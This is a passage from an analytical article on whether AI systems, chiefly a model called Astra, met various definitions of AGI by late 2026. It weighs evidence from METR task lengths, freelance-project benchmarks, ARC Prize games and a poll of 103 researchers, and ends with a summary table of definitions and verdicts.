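METR measures something else, the length of task that AI can complete. In November 2026 it reported that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. These were largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's own definition of AGI includes projects that take an expert months. If a month of work is 160 hours and the trend continues, models would reach month-long tasks in

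$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{160}{27}\right) \approx 9 \text{ months}.$$

That would still be a 50% success rate on mostly one kind of work, and employers expect employees to finish more than half of their projects.

The trend may also not carry over to other work. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some hours-long jobs in minutes. So a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that AI can do any job that takes three working days.

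Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. These figures are poor evidence of whether AI meets a definition of AGI based on what it could feasibly do. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email once a month counts as a user, but that does not show that AI could do their job. A firm may also ignore a system that could do half its work.

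AI adoption can change freelance work without simply removing it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients may be paying people to do more ambitious things with AI. This is compatible with AI being able to do 41% of last year's projects, because clients in 2026 are asking for different ones.

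### Abilities and learning

Nobody has published a total score on the most detailed ability definition since GPT-5's 57, so we don't know how the newest models would do. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, but its 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath wouldn't raise its total, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. About half of the points GPT-5 missed were for memory.

Two graders might give Astra different scores for memory, depending on whether they count memories stored outside the model. When a long conversation runs out of space in OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search what it said earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion". But Brockman told Stratechery that it was a detail whether a system kept its memories in a scratchpad or in the model itself, as long as it could learn from people and adapt to them.

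It is easier to judge whether a system meets other definitions based on ability. Hassabis requires the physical skill of elite athletes, which no system has, and the ability to invent something like general relativity. Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving the previous best figure of 240. The result is new mathematics, but Hassabis doesn't count better answers to existing questions. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

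At the other extreme, anyone who defines AGI by generality alone can say it arrived before Astra. Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. He reasons that predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of things, whereas a chess program learns only chess. This may be true of language models, which don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, but it isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Being able to attempt anything is also a low bar for AGI, since Astra's failures on freelance work show that a model can meet it and still be far from doing everything well.

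The learning definition has the most surprising result. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more attempts than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when it eventually won. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the standard for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so by this measure it learned the games more efficiently than the typical successful player.

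ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It doesn't claim that Astra qualifies, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of what people learn. Whether Astra is as efficient as a human also depends on which resource one counts. Astra used fewer actions than people, but a run through the test cost about $19,000, which would have paid people for almost 1,500 attempts at single games. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity a human brain would use in one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent. None of these figures includes the vast amount of text Astra was trained on, which is what Joscha Bach objects to.

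### What 103 researchers said

Brockman predicted that a model around this time would cross "most people's" threshold for AGI. In the Cybernews poll of 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Astra's release, 22.3% of AI researchers said that AGI exists. Astra had therefore not crossed most researchers' threshold, even though the poll's definition was fairly easy to meet. It required only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

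The 22.3% figure is imprecise because the poll was small. It represents 23 of 103 respondents, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Playtech reports that 43.7% of the respondents came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. They had published or contributed to AI research, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. Their fields ranged from alignment to planning, so many may not have been specialists in the newest models.

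Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Only 20 people (19.4%) said that current methods are enough to reach AGI, so at least three of the 23 who said that AGI exists must have given a different answer about the methods. Yet if AGI exists, somebody has already built it with current methods. Slightly more people (26.2%) said that AI can already improve itself with little human help than said that AGI exists. A respondent can consistently think that AI can improve itself but isn't AGI, because AI research is only one kind of intellectual work. Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence exists, and 69.6% thought that it still required a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

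### Which definitions had AI met by late 2026?

The table applies the main definitions to the best systems available by early December 2026. "Not shown" means the evidence falls short of the definition but is too limited to rule out that a system meets it. "Unmeasured" means nobody has published the results needed to judge.

| Definition | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level of ability (Agüera y Arcas) | Language models can attempt almost any request made in words | Met, some years ago |
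| A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person (Cybernews) | Very high scores in mathematics and on unfamiliar games, but most freelance projects still fail | Debatable, since "a wide range" has no threshold |
| An agent whose app is briefly worth a billion dollars (Huang, spring) | Huang offered it as a scenario, and no test exists | Unmeasured |
| Most purely cognitive labour, with better quality, speed and cost (tracker definition) | 41.3% of a selection of freelance projects at equal or better quality | Not shown; speed and cost against people largely unmeasured |
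| Most economically valuable work, done better than people (OpenAI's charter) | The same 41.3%, which includes work that was only as good | Not shown |
| The vast majority of non-physical work, including projects of several months (METR) | Half of 27-hour tasks, mostly in software | Not met |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | The best model fails 58.7% of the freelance projects | Not met |
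| The abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57 points for GPT-5 in 2025, and no total for later models | Unmeasured |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of game levels | Met for small games; otherwise unmeasured |
| Every human cognitive capability and elite physical skill (Hassabis) | No system has an athlete's physical skill | Not met |
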